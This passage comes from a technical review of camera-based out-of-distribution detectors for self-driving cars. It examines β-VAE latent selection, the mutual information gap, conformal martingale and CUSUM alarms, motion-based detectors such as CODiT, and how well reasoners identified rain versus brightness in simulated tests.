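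They tested part of this idea on images of simple shapes, gradually raising the amount of information the model could use from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, the model recorded only the shape's position. It added size at about 6 nats, then the kind of shape and its rotation. They gave this model the true factors, so the result shows which factors are worth recording first, but not whether a network would find them on its own.

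This suggests that in street scenes, a β-VAE will encode changes that affect many pixels, such as brightness, before it encodes a few pedestrians. Consistent with this, Sundar and colleagues found that when the background varied, all the latent variables contained information about it, and it was difficult to find one for traffic or pedestrians. Increasing the number of latent variables to 100 did not help.

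In *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) explain the effect of β differently. They show that the KL penalty, averaged over the training images, is the sum of three quantities: the information the latent variables carry about the image, the statistical dependence between latent variables, and the departure of each latent variable's overall distribution from the standard normal. They attribute the β-VAE's success to the penalty on dependence. But a higher β also increases the penalty on the information, which the detector needs. Their variant, the β-TCVAE, applies the higher weight only to the dependence, and separated factors better than the β-VAE at high β.

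Ramakrishna and colleagues mention the β-TCVAE but chose the β-VAE, which they describe as widely used because a single setting controls the disentanglement. This is a weak reason, since the β-TCVAE also has only one such setting. More recent methods have added settings. For example, *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) uses one weight for the KL penalty, another for dependence, and a target for the amount of information, with the β-VAE as a special case. None of these losses uses factor labels, and *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) contains a proof that unlabelled images alone cannot guarantee disentanglement.

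### Earlier ways of choosing the latent variables

For each factor, Sundar and colleagues trained a β-VAE on images that shared one value of that factor, such as daytime, and kept a second set that covered all its values, such as day and night. They calculated each latent variable's average KL divergence in each set and chose the variable whose average differed most between the two. This was the 6th of 30 for time of day, the 15th for traffic and the 30th for pedestrians. Their account of the traffic network is inconsistent, because the text says they selected one with five latent variables, which can't have a 15th, while the summary of results lists one with 30.

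They chose β (between 1.0 and 1.9) and the number of latent variables (5, 10, 20 or 30) by hand. They preferred networks that had a low loss but reconstructed images badly when the factor took a value absent from training.

In a work-in-progress paper, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained a single VAE on 4,780 CARLA images with three levels of rain, three of illumination and two times of day. For each number of latent variables, they found the β with the lowest loss, then used a measure of disentanglement to choose among the resulting networks. This gave β = 1.4 and 30 latent variables. Nine of these variables formed the detector, with L30 as the reasoner for rain and L3 for illumination.

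The loss is a poor guide for choosing β. Because KL is never negative, raising β can only raise the lowest loss a network can reach, so a search for the lowest loss should end at β = 1. In the 2021 paper, two of three such searches ended there and the third ended at 1.2. The previous year's value of 1.4 is hard to explain except by chance in the search or training. The 2021 procedure uses the measure of disentanglement from the start.

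### Dividing the images by factor

The 2021 procedure begins with labelled images. Ramakrishna and colleagues define a partition as a set of images in which one factor varies more than the others. To build one, they put the factor values on a common scale, group images so that only the chosen factor changes within a group, and merge the groups. The labels affect the choice of settings and latent variables, but the VAE's loss does not use them.

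The paper's example of a rain partition doesn't satisfy the definition, because brightness varies more than rain. Some images in the partition have 22 percent rain and 9 percent brightness, and the others have 50 percent of both.

The partitions in the CARLA experiment are better because brightness varies much less than rain in the three rain scenes, where it is either 0 or 10 percent. However, these scenes come from two roads, so some differ in road as well as rain. With only three scenes, a latent variable that responds to roadside buildings could appear to respond to rain.

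Ramakrishna and colleagues also tried the procedure on four scenes from nuImages, a collection of annotated street photographs derived from nuScenes. Its labels do not grade factors such as traffic, so the team had to set the limits by hand. They counted one to five vehicles as medium traffic and more than five as high, and did the same for pedestrians.

### The mutual information gap

Ramakrishna and colleagues compare VAEs with different settings using the mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues introduced. MIG is based on entropy and mutual information. The entropy H(v) measures the uncertainty about a factor v. For example, if rain has three equally common levels, its entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The mutual information I(z; v) is how much knowing the latent variable z reduces that uncertainty. In the rain example, it is zero if z is unrelated to rain and about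 1.58 bits if z determines the rain level.

For each factor v_k, the calculation finds the latent variable with the most information about it, z_first, and the one with the second most, z_second. With K factors, the gap is

MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [ I(z_first; v_k) − I(z_second; v_k) ] / H(v_k).

Suppose the best latent variable has 1.50 bits of information about rain and the second best has 0.20. The gap for rain is then (1.50 − 0.20) / 1.58, or about 0.82. The gap reaches its maximum of 1 when one latent variable determines the factor and no other has any information about it. Chen and colleagues subtract the second-best value to penalise latent variables that duplicate each other and factors that are mixed across several latent variables.

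### Searching for β and the number of latent variables

Computing the gap for a pair of settings requires training a new VAE, so trying every pair is slow. Bayesian optimisation reduces the number of trials. After a few random trials, it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the gap for untried settings, with an uncertainty for each prediction. It then picks the settings with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far, trains a VAE with them, measures the gap and updates the model.

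Ramakrishna and colleagues searched over 30 to 200 latent variables and β values from 1 to 5. They compared Bayesian optimisation with a grid search, which tries every combination on a list, and with random choice.

| Search | Trials | Time | Highest MIG | Latent variables | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 360 | 182 hours | 0.0017 | 30 | 1.4 |
| Random | 50 | 20 hours | 0.00032 | 40 | 1.5 |
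| Bayesian optimisation | at most 50 | 14 hours | 0.0018 | 30 | 1.4 |

Bayesian optimisation found its best settings at the 16th trial and stopped early. This saves a lot of work compared with the grid search, which matters to anyone who has to repeat the design for a new camera. The comparison with random search is weaker evidence because it apparently uses only one run of each method, and a luckier random search could have found the same settings.

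The chosen number of latent variables, 30, is the smallest the search allowed and was also the smallest in the work-in-progress paper. A smaller number may well have done better. For nuScenes, Sundar and colleagues tried 5 to 30 latent variables and chose the largest number.

*Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform* (2021) adopted the same values, 30 latent variables and β = 1.4, for a small robot, although its training images came from nuScenes and the robot's own camera. *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* (2024) reports that Bayesian optimisation also gave these values for another small robot in a model town. But the procedure selected β = 1.1 for nuImages, so 1.4 isn't universal. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) calls finding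 the best β practically intractable.

### Picking the latent variables for rain and brightness

With the VAE trained, Ramakrishna and colleagues rank its 30 latent variables separately for each partition. They take three steps for each latent variable:

1. Compute its KL for every image in a scene.
2. Take the absolute difference in KL between each image and the next, and average these differences over the scene.
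3. Calculate the variance of these averages across the scenes in the partition.

A high variance is supposed to mean that the latent variable responds to the factor that distinguishes the scenes. The four latent variables with the highest variance were kept for each factor, a number chosen by judgement. Keeping too few could leave out informative latent variables, and keeping too many would bring in uninformative ones. The variances for the CARLA design are below, with a dash where a latent variable was not among the top four.

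| Latent variable | Variance across rain scenes | Variance across brightness scenes |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| L25 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| L0 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| L20 | – | 0.07 |
| L29 | 0.02 | – |

The detector uses these five latent variables, the union of the two lists, and scores an image by averaging their KL values. (The paper's text lists five latent variables for each factor instead of four, but the union is the same.) The highest latent variable in each list becomes the reasoner for that factor, so the KL of L2 is the score for rain and the KL of L25 is the score for brightness. Further steps turn these scores into alarms. For nuImages, the detector used four latent variables, with L9 as the reasoner for traffic and L22 as the reasoner for pedestrians.

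The numbering of the 30 positions is arbitrary. If the network is retrained from a different random start, it could encode rain in any of them, so an engineer has to repeat the ranking after every retraining.

The ranking uses differences between consecutive images. Because each training scene has one rain level, these differences show how much a latent variable's KL fluctuates during a scene, but little about how high it is. A latent variable with a KL of exactly 1 throughout the light-rain scene and exactly 4 throughout the heavy-rain scene would separate the two perfectly, but it would come last in the ranking because all its differences would be zero.

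The method probably detects the level indirectly. KL contains the term μ²/2, so a small change in the mean changes KL by about |μ| times as much. If the mean fluctuates by 0.1 between images, KL changes by about 0.05 when the mean is 0.5, and by about 0.3 when it is 3. A latent variable whose mean moves away from zero in heavy rain will therefore also show larger differences there. Comparing the average KL of the scenes would have been simpler, and is close to what Sundar and colleagues did.

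One caption in the 2021 paper could mislead readers who choose latent variables from a plot, though the ranking doesn't depend on it. The caption places informative variables near μ = 0 and ln σ² = 0, where KL is zero. But Burgess and colleagues show that a latent variable that stays at this point carries no information, and Ramakrishna and colleagues themselves wrote in 2020 that informative latent variables have higher KL.

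### How well does the encoder separate rain from brightness?

A gap of 0.0018 is very small on a scale that goes up to 1. Each factor had three equally common values in its partition, so its entropy was 1.58 bits. On average, the best latent variable for a factor had only about 0.003 bits more information about it than the second best. Still, 0.0018 was the largest gap of any network in the three searches. It was 25 times the gap in the work-in-progress paper (0.000072), which used different images, and three times the gap for nuImages (0.0006).

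The reasoners may still be useful even if the gap is small. MIG measures how much the information about a factor is concentrated in one latent variable, but a reasoner needs a latent variable that responds to only one factor. Three invented networks show the difference. The numbers are shares of each factor's entropy.

| Network | Information about rain | Information about brightness | MIG | Can KL scores identify the cause? |
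|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 in L1 | 0.8 in L2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| B | 0.8 in L1 | 0.8 in L1 | 0.8 | No |
| C | 0.8 in L1, 0.8 in L2 | 0.8 in L3, 0.8 in L4 | 0 | Yes |

Network B scores as well as network A even though one of its latent variables contains all the factors. *FAVAE* (2019) describes this problem in experiments with simple data, where a large β put all the factors into one latent variable and MIG rose. Network C scores zero only because its latent variables duplicate each other, and this duplication does not harm a reasoner.

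The variances are more informative here, and they show that the CARLA network is not much like network C. L2, the reasoner for rain, has a variance of 0.09 across the rain scenes and 0.07 across the brightness scenes, so it responds almost equally to both. L25, the reasoner for brightness, responds much more to brightness than to rain, but it still ranks second for rain. L0 has a high variance for both conditions. Each variance comes from only three scenes, so the order of L2 and L25 for rain could easily change with a few more.

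Ramakrishna and colleagues claim only partial disentanglement, in which the most informative latent variables form one group and the less informative ones another. They consider full disentanglement extremely hard to achieve with real images, and argue that partial disentanglement is enough to bring substantial gains. When it succeeds, they even expect the lists for different factors to be mostly the same.

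That is a sensible goal for the detector, which only has to detect a change and can ignore the latent variables that add noise. But it doesn't help identify the cause. If the lists for rain and brightness contain the same latent variables, the encoder has separated useful information from useless information, but not rain from brightness.

Imperfect separation may still work, because a reasoner reports its factor only when its score passes a threshold. L25 can therefore respond to rain as long as that response stays below the threshold. In the CARLA test scenes, the two reasoners told rain and brightness apart. But the margin depends on how extreme the conditions are, and a strong enough change in brightness might push L2 over its threshold too. When two factors are correlated and share a latent variable, Ramakrishna and colleagues would report both as causes, which is honest but less useful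 to a system that has to choose a response.

Better disentanglement could even make the detector worse at detecting a new road. Its five latent variables were chosen because they varied with rain or brightness, so it can respond to a new road only if the road also affects some of them. If the encoder recorded the road only in L7, which the detector does not use, the car could enter an unfamiliar street without an alarm. An engineer could avoid this by adding a partition for roads, or by including every latent variable that carries information.

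Chen and colleagues' results give two further reasons for caution. In their experiments with computer-generated faces, models were less likely to separate the factors when some combinations of factors were more common than others, as they are in real weather. They also changed one latent variable of a β-VAE at a time and examined the faces the decoder produced. Far outside the usual range, changes that should have affected only one attribute, such as baldness, also affected others. This result concerns the decoder, and the detector uses only the encoder. But the reasoners also have to work outside the usual range, and they were chosen by a ranking that used only rain and brightness levels from the training images.

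## How do scores on single frames become an alarm?

The latent variables chosen for the detector give one score per image. Raising an alarm at every high score would cause false alarms, because high scores also occur in familiar conditions. In a braking simulation by Cai and Koutsoukos, the rain was within its training range, but the car passed a speed-limit sign that the VAE could not reconstruct accurately, and the detector scored the images as unfamiliar until the sign was out of view. Braking hard for every such sign would endanger the traffic behind the car.

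Cai and Koutsoukos therefore brought to driving a method for accumulating evidence, and Ramakrishna and colleagues adopted it a year later. The method converts scores into p-values, combines several p-values into a quantity called a martingale, and adds up the martingale's logarithm over time. It raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold.

### Comparing a score with the calibration set

Before the car drives, engineers set aside some in-distribution images that they don't use to train the VAE. These n images form the calibration set. The engineers compute a nonconformity score α_i for each one and store it. For a new image with score α, the detector computes

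p = (number of calibration images with α_i ≥ α) / n.

Ramakrishna and colleagues used 2,000 calibration images. If 100 of them score at least as high as a new image, its p-value is 0.05. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the score measures. P-values from a KL divergence can therefore be compared with p-values from a reconstruction error. But about one familiar image in 20 has a p-value of 0.05 or less, which is far too many to stop for.

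### Combining the last 20 p-values

A martingale here is the capital of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets that p-values will be small. Each p-value multiplies the capital by ε p^(ε−1), where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.04 multiplies the capital by 2.5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. For familiar images, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the factor averages exactly 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average.

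A smaller ε wins more on extremely small p-values and loses more on ordinary ones. Since nobody knows in advance which ε will do best, the simple mixture martingale averages over all of them. Calculated over the last M p-values, its value is

V_t = ∫₀¹ [ ∏ ε p_i^(ε−1) ] dε, with the product running from i = t − M + 1 to t.

The CARLA detector used M = 20. The table gives the natural logarithm of V_t for some invented windows.

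| Last 20 p-values | ln V_t |
|---|---|
| All 0.5 | −2.1 |
| One 0.0005, the others 0.5 | −1.3 |
| Seven 0.0005, the others 0.5 | 17.8 |
| All 0.05 | 16.3 |
| All 0.0005 | 88.9 |

A single very odd image, such as one showing an unfamiliar sign, barely changes the result. Seven such images have about as much effect as a whole window of mildly odd images.

### Adding up over time

The cumulative sum procedure, CUSUM, comes from industrial quality control. It starts at S_0 = 0 and updates with every image:

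S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln V_t − ω).

Subtracting the constant ω each time keeps ordinary fluctuations from building up. An alarm sounds when S_t exceeds a threshold τ. For the CARLA detector, ω was 14 and τ was 100.

Suppose a car has processed 20 images with p-values of 0.5, and then enters conditions in which every image has a p-value of 0.05. The log martingale first exceeds 14 at the 19th new image, when nearly all the images in the window are new. From the 20th new image on, the sum grows by 2.3 per image. It passes 100 at the 63rd. At 13 images a second, that is almost five seconds after the change.

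Much stranger images set off the alarm sooner. Here every new image has a p-value of 1/2001:

| New images | ln V_t | S_t |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13.4 | 0 |
| 7 | 17.8 | 4 |
| 8 | 22.5 | 12 |
| 9 | 27.4 | 26 |
| 10 | 32.5 | 44 |
| 11 | 37.7 | 68 |
| 12 | 43.1 | 97 |
| 13 | 48.5 | 132 |

The alarm comes at the 13th image, one second after the change.

The sum can also take a long time to come down. After ten seconds of such images, it is near 9,000. On familiar images it falls by only about 16 per image, so the alarm would continue for about 45 seconds after conditions returned to normal. Resetting the sum to zero after an alarm, as Cai and Koutsoukos recommend, avoids this.

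### When the p-value is zero

If a new image scores higher than every calibration image, the formula gives p = 0. The factor ε p^(ε−1) is then infinite for every ε below 1, and so are the martingale and the sum. A single image therefore sets off the alarm, which the method is meant to prevent. The sum also stays infinite however many times ω is subtracted from it.

Familiar images can also score higher than every calibration image. With 2,000 calibration images, a new image from the same source has a 1 in 2,001 chance of doing so. At 13 images a second, that would happen about every two and a half minutes on average.

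The usual correction counts the new image as one of the images it is compared with:

p = (1 + number of calibration images with α_i ≥ α) / (n + 1).

The smallest possible p-value is now 1/(n + 1), or 1/2001 here, and the log martingale over 20 images can't exceed about 89. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains that, for any t between 0 and 1, a familiar image has a probability of at most t of getting a corrected p-value of t or less. The uncorrected p-value breaks this rule slightly because it can be zero.

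Cai and Koutsoukos print the uncorrected formula, as do Ramakrishna and colleagues. A working program has to handle zeros somehow, perhaps by replacing them with a tiny number, and the size of that number affects how quickly the alarm sounds.

### Emergency braking in rain, and lines painted on the road

In the braking experiment by Cai and Koutsoukos, a car approached a stopped vehicle from about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 kilometres an hour. The training images had rain between 0 and 20 percent, and on ordinary test images the error in the estimated distance averaged 0.56 metres. The rain increased gradually in each of 200 simulated approaches, and in 92 of them it went above 20 percent. In one of these 92, the error grew to almost 11 metres and the car hit the stopped vehicle.

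The VAE detector rebuilds each image N times from different random draws of the latent variables, giving N p-values per image, and then applies CUSUM. The Deep SVDD detector computes one p-value per image, combines the last N, and compares the log martingale directly with a threshold. Both detected all 92 approaches with too much rain. Detection delay is measured from the moment the rain passed 20 percent.

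| Detector | N | False alarms in 108 familiar approaches | Average delay (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 5 | 0 | 19.8 |
| VAE | 10 | 0 | 18.7 |
| VAE | 20 | 0 | 18.5 |
| Deep SVDD | 5 | 1 | 20.9 |
| Deep SVDD | 10 | 0 | 17.8 |
| Deep SVDD | 20 | 0 | 13.3 |

These are the settings with the fewest false alarms for each N. Lower thresholds shortened the delay, down to 12.0 images, but caused one or two false alarms.

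At 20 images a second, a delay of 18.5 images lasts 0.9 seconds, during which a car at 95 kilometres an hour covers about 24 of its 100 metres. Some delay is to be expected, because the rain increased by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points per image. After 18 images, the rain was still only 2 to 9 points above the training range, so detecting it by then is rather impressive. However, the thresholds were chosen by searching for settings with an average delay under 25 images, apparently on the same 200 approaches, so results on new drives would probably be somewhat worse.

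The other experiment used a network that steers, accelerates and brakes directly from camera images. An attacker had painted black lines on the road to lead the car off course. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 runs, although the car crashed in only 69. Cai and Koutsoukos report no false-alarm count for roads without the lines, so we can't tell from the perfect detection rate whether the detectors were too sensitive. The researchers used only 127 calibration images.

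### How quickly the 2021 detector and its rivals responded

Ramakrishna and colleagues changed the conditions abruptly, for example from 40 to 60 percent rain. They ran each detector 20 times on each of their four OOD scenes and averaged the delay across the scenes.

| Detector | Average delay (images) |
|---|---|
| β-VAE detector | 12.6 |
| β-VAE reasoners | about 11.5 |
| Deep SVDD, one classifier | 11 |
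| Deep SVDD, chain of two | 11.2 |
| VAE reconstruction, one classifier | 13 |
| VAE reconstruction, chain of two | 12.9 |

All the delays are between 0.8 and 1 second. A car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel 12 to 14 metres in that time. The detectors' delays differ so little that a slightly different threshold could reverse their order.

The β-VAE detector's delay is close to the 13 images calculated above, so the OOD images probably scored higher than nearly all the calibration images. The reasoners had stricter settings, ω = 18 and τ = 130, and would need 14 images to raise an alarm even if every new image had the smallest corrected p-value. Their average delay was only 11.5 images, which suggests that some p-values were zero, or that the p-values were already low before the change.

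On the nuImages street photographs, the detector missed the first five images of the OOD sequence and the pedestrian reasoner missed the first nine. The cameras took two photographs a second, so these delays were at least 2.5 and 4.5 seconds.

### A separate test for sudden changes

Conditions can change abruptly even when both the old and new ones are familiar, as when a car leaves a tunnel. Finding these changes is called change-point detection. Ramakrishna and colleagues treat it as a separate problem, in which the detector compares the current image with the preceding ones instead of with the training data.

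Their test needs no calibration set. It averages the KL score over the last 20 images and applies CUSUM directly to that average, with ω = 0.75 and τ = 1.2. In simulated drives of 50 seconds, it detected a jump in brightness after 11 images. In another drive, the brightness rose at 9.5 seconds and returned to normal at 29.5 seconds, and the test identified both changes.

The formula doesn't quite match the stated aim, because it compares the average score with a fixed level of 0.75 rather than with earlier scores. It would miss a jump between two familiar conditions that both score below 0.75, and it would raise an alarm for a constant scene that scores above 0.75. The published tests all used brightness outside the training range, so they don't show this problem.

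### What exchangeability guarantees

This method's statistical guarantees depend on the sequence of images being exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of it is equally probable. Independent draws from one source satisfy this condition. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that conformal p-values from an exchangeable sequence are independent and evenly distributed between 0 and 1.

The martingale then limits the probability of a false alarm. If it starts at 1 and keeps every p-value, the probability that it ever falsely reaches the alarm threshold λ is at most 1/λ, however long the drive. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) gives the example of a threshold of 100, which limits this probability to 1 percent.

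Video frames are not exchangeable, because each frame closely resembles the one before it. Cai and Koutsoukos point out that a martingale over the whole drive would keep growing even on familiar images, so they use a short window. They argue that a camera records images much faster than the scene changes, so the images within a window differ mainly by random noise and can be treated as exchangeable.

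I think that argument is the weakest part of the method. Twenty copies of one image are exchangeable, since reordering them changes nothing, but their p-values are all the same. The p-values are only independent if the new images are also exchangeable with the calibration images, and a window filled with one view is not. Suppose a car stops at a red light in front of a familiar but slightly unusual building, and the p-value is 0.05, meaning that one familiar view in 20 is at least this unusual. The p-value stays near 0.05 while the car waits, and with the CARLA settings the alarm sounds in under five seconds.

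Cai and Koutsoukos's VAE detector has the same problem within a single image. It compares all N reconstructions with the same original, so an image that is hard to reconstruct gives N small p-values. This may be why the speed-limit sign affected the VAE detector more than the Deep SVDD detector.

A sliding window would weaken the guarantee even if the p-values were independent. The chance that the log martingale exceeds 14 would be at most one in 1.2 million at any one image. But because the window drops old p-values, this bound would not cover the whole drive, and each new image would be another opportunity for a false alarm.

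*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) describes a version of CUSUM that compares the martingale's current value with its lowest earlier value and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches γ. On exchangeable data, the average time to a false alarm is guaranteed to be at least γ observations. This guarantee doesn't apply to the version used for driving, because that version adds up log martingales from overlapping windows and one p-value can therefore count in 20 successive terms.

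Ramakrishna and colleagues chose ω and τ by counting false alarms in several trial runs. This is a reasonable way to set up a detector for one simulator, but the chosen values may not work on other roads. They also changed a great deal between datasets. For nuImages, ω was 2 and τ was 10.

### One calibration set for the whole drive

The detector compares every image with the same calibration set, which makes the p-values dependent even when the images are independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates this with two calibration sets that give different p-values for the same score. If a calibration set happens to contain few high scores, every p-value in the drive will be too low.

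Bates and colleagues calculated how much this matters for Fisher's method, another way of combining p-values. If a test designed to give false alarms 5 percent of the time combines three times as many p-values as there are calibration examples, its true rate is 20.5 percent. For 20 p-values and 2,000 calibration images, their formula gives about 5.1 percent, so within one window the effect is negligible compared with that of the similarity between neighbouring frames.

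The 2,000 images are also less varied than you would expect from so many, because they came from the same eight simulated scenes as the training images, and neighbouring images in a scene are nearly identical. A calibration set with one image from each of 2,000 different drives would be much better evidence of what familiar images look like.

### Unfamiliar motion

The martingale ignores the order of the p-values in its window. Playing a film of a car backwards gives the same 20 p-values, and so the same martingale. The detectors described so far cannot detect dangerous movement if each image looks ordinary on its own.

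*Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (Feng, Ng and Easwaran, 2021) uses optical flow, which estimates how far each part of the picture has moved between two images, assuming that a moving point keeps its brightness. Seven consecutive images give six flow fields. One encoder receives the horizontal movements and another receives the vertical ones. Each encoder has 12 latent variables. The score is the sum of all 24 KL divergences, so nobody has to select latent variables by hand.

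Feng and colleagues tested their detector on simulated events such as a crash ahead, a pedestrian suddenly appearing in the lane, and violent vertical shaking. These were the hardest to detect of the kinds of events tested. With thresholds that caught 95 percent of the OOD examples, precision was 0.48, so more than half the alarms were false. The VAE detector of Cai and Koutsoukos scored 0.40 and the β-VAE 0.41. Precision rose to 0.83 after Feng and colleagues replaced the standard normal distribution in the penalty with one fitted to the flow values in the training images, and used a different distance to measure the departure from it.

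Flow also responds to moving raindrops, but hardly at all to fog. Feng and colleagues count this weak response to fog as an advantage because movement remains detectable in poor visibility, but fog itself then needs another detector. Their flow score has no p-values and no bound on false alarms. A short companion paper, *Robust Out-of-distribution Motion Detection and Localization in Autonomous CPS* (2021), adds a calibration set and p-values to a similar score.

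### CODiT and the order of frames

*CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) makes the order of frames part of the score. The method takes a window of 16 frames and either leaves it unchanged, plays it at double speed, shuffles it, reverses it, or reverses only its second half. A network trained on familiar driving then predicts which of these five options was applied. Its error is the nonconformity score, because it should be larger on unfamiliar sequences.

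One alteration might be easy to recognise even in an unfamiliar window, so CODiT repeats the test n times and combines the corrected p-values with Fisher's method. If t is their product, the combined p-value is

t × Σ (−ln t)^i / i!, with i running from 0 to n − 1.

Two p-values of 0.1 combine to 0.01 × (1 + 4.61), or 0.056. The detector raises an alarm if the result is below the false-alarm rate the engineer has chosen.

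CODiT can detect a camera that has frozen on one image, a fault that the VAE and β-VAE detectors mostly missed. The image itself is ordinary, but a clip of it looks the same played forwards or backwards. A car waiting at a traffic light records almost the same kind of clip, so the training data would need to include plenty of stops to avoid false alarms.

Kaur and colleagues also compared detection delays in weather that gradually worsened. They used image-editing software to add fog, snow and darkness to clear CARLA drives, and set each threshold to accept 95 percent of familiar windows. They measured delays in windows, counted from the first OOD window.

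| Condition | VAE | β-VAE | Optical flow | CODiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 33.1 | 19.7 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Snow | not available | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Darkness | 72.8 | 4.1 | 85.4 | 1.4 |

The β-VAE detected snow quickly and darkness fairly quickly, but in fog its AUROC was 0.41, worse than guessing. Its short delays with rain and brightness evidently don't carry over to every kind of weather. The developers of a competing method made this comparison and trained all the detectors on clear days only, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

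CODiT has a theorem that limits the false-alarm rate for a single window. The theorem requires independent calibration windows, so Kaur and colleagues take only one from each recorded drive, which left 14 in one experiment. The false-alarm rate was then well below the chosen limit. With about 862 overlapping windows it averaged close to the limit, but the theorem doesn't cover these because they aren't independent. The proof also treats the n p-values as independent although they all come from the same window, much like the N reconstructions of one image.

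For the theorem to cover a whole drive, every window would need a fresh calibration set, which Kaur and colleagues consider too slow for real-time use. They therefore tested the detectors with a fixed set. On familiar CARLA drives, CODiT's false-alarm rate stayed near the chosen limit on average. The VAE detector's rate was far below the limit, and the β-VAE's varied more from trial to trial.

### Tests that allow for dependence

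*Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024) extends CODiT to drives of any length by merging the results of overlapping windows. One merging rule, the Bonferroni method, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of windows and works however strongly the windows depend on each other. The rule gets stricter as drives get longer. With 1,000 windows and a 5 percent limit, an alarm requires at least one window with a p-value below 0.00005.

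Other recent methods permit limited kinds of dependence. *Conformal changepoint localization* (2026) includes a version for sequences in which observations more than m steps apart are independent, but it is meant to locate a change in a recorded sequence. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) covers real-time detection and approximately controls false alarms if the dependence fades quickly and the statistics of the sequence stay constant over time. A drive from open country into a town violates the second condition even if the training data includes both. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) gives the calibration scores different weights and obtains a false-alarm guarantee without assuming exchangeability.

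Bhattacharyya and Ramdas speed up detection instead. If a martingale has run since the start of a drive, its value falls on familiar images and must recover after a change, so the delay can grow in proportion to the time already driven. They start a new martingale at every observation and combine them with suitable weights. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of that time, and the false-alarm guarantee still holds. In one simulation, the restarted method detected a late change about 350 times faster. It would be a principled replacement for the sliding window if its proofs did not assume independent observations.

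A car could get nearly independent p-values by using only images taken far enough apart. But if the view takes two seconds to change substantially, collecting 20 of them takes 40 seconds, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels more than half a kilometre in that time. The detectors that respond within a second do so by counting nearly identical images as separate evidence.

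## Did the detector name the right cause in tests?

In simulated driving, the two reasoners built by Ramakrishna and colleagues distinguished heavy rain from strong brightness in every run plotted in the paper. On an unfamiliar road, where neither was the cause, the system scored only 46 percent at ruling both out. There is much less evidence from real streets, where the main test used 70 photographs from a single scene.

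### The first four experiments

For their 2020 work-in-progress paper, Ramakrishna and colleagues tested the detector and reasoners on four short drives and plotted the results:

1. Rain and illumination stayed within their training ranges. The detector and both reasoners stayed below their thresholds.
2. The rain changed after three seconds. The detector and the rain reasoner raised an alarm, but the illumination reasoner did not.
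3. Rain and illumination both left their training ranges after three seconds. The detector and both reasoners raised an alarm.
4. The car drove on a new road with familiar rain and illumination. The detector's score started to rise immediately, but both reasoners stayed below their thresholds.

The reasoners gave the right answer each time. The team also changed the illumination alone and reported similar results, but left out the plot for lack of space.

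In these experiments, the detector had 97.2 percent precision, 86.32 percent recall and an F1 of 91.10 percent. These figures measure only how well it recognised that an input was unfamiliar. The paper has no such scores for the reasoners, so the plots are the only evidence that they found the right cause.

The recall is probably lower than the precision because of the detection delay. The plots cover six seconds. If conditions change halfway through and the alarm comes one second later, the detector misses a third of the OOD images even with no other mistakes.

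The team chose the detector's CUSUM settings because they gave the fewest false positives, under 1 percent, on six scenes. The paper does not specify whether the four experiments were among those six. If they were, the detector would probably do somewhat worse on new drives.

### Five scenes in the 2021 study

In 2021, Ramakrishna and colleagues used longer scenes, each lasting 20 seconds and containing 260 images. In the three weather scenes, conditions changed abruptly after two seconds. The table gives the results they plotted.

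| Scene | Rain | Brightness | Road | Detector | Rain reasoner | Brightness reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0% | 0% | 3 | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Heavy rain | 40%, then 60% | 0% | 2 | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Strong brightness | 0% | 25%, then 60% | 2 | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Both | 50%, then 75% | 40%, then 60% | 2 | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| New road | 0% | 0% | 7 | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

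The result for strong brightness was better than expected from the ranking of latent variables. L2, the latent variable the rain reasoner uses, had responded almost as much to brightness as to rain in the training scenes, but in the test the rain reasoner's score changed only slightly when the brightness jumped and stayed below its threshold.

The team ran each detector 20 times on each scene but published precision and recall only for the detectors. It would be useful to know in how many of the 20 bright runs the rain reasoner raised a false alarm. Even then, we would learn little about other scenes, because 20 runs of one simulated scene are much weaker evidence than drives through 20 different scenes.

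The scenes also tested for missed detections better than for false alarms. Before the change, rain and brightness always had values that also occurred in the training images. No scene had 20 percent rain, for example. The hardest familiar images came at the start of the scene with both changes. They had 50 percent rain and 40 percent brightness, which did not occur together in training, and the detector raised no alarm. But these images lasted only two seconds, about twice the usual detection delay.

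The familiar scene is on road 3. The stated training range includes roads 1, 2 and 3, but the description of the eight training scenes mentions only roads 1 and 2. If that description is complete, the detector's response to a new road depends on which road it is, because it classified road 3 as familiar and another unseen road as OOD. That may be reasonable if road 3 resembles the first two.

### Why the F1 score is so high

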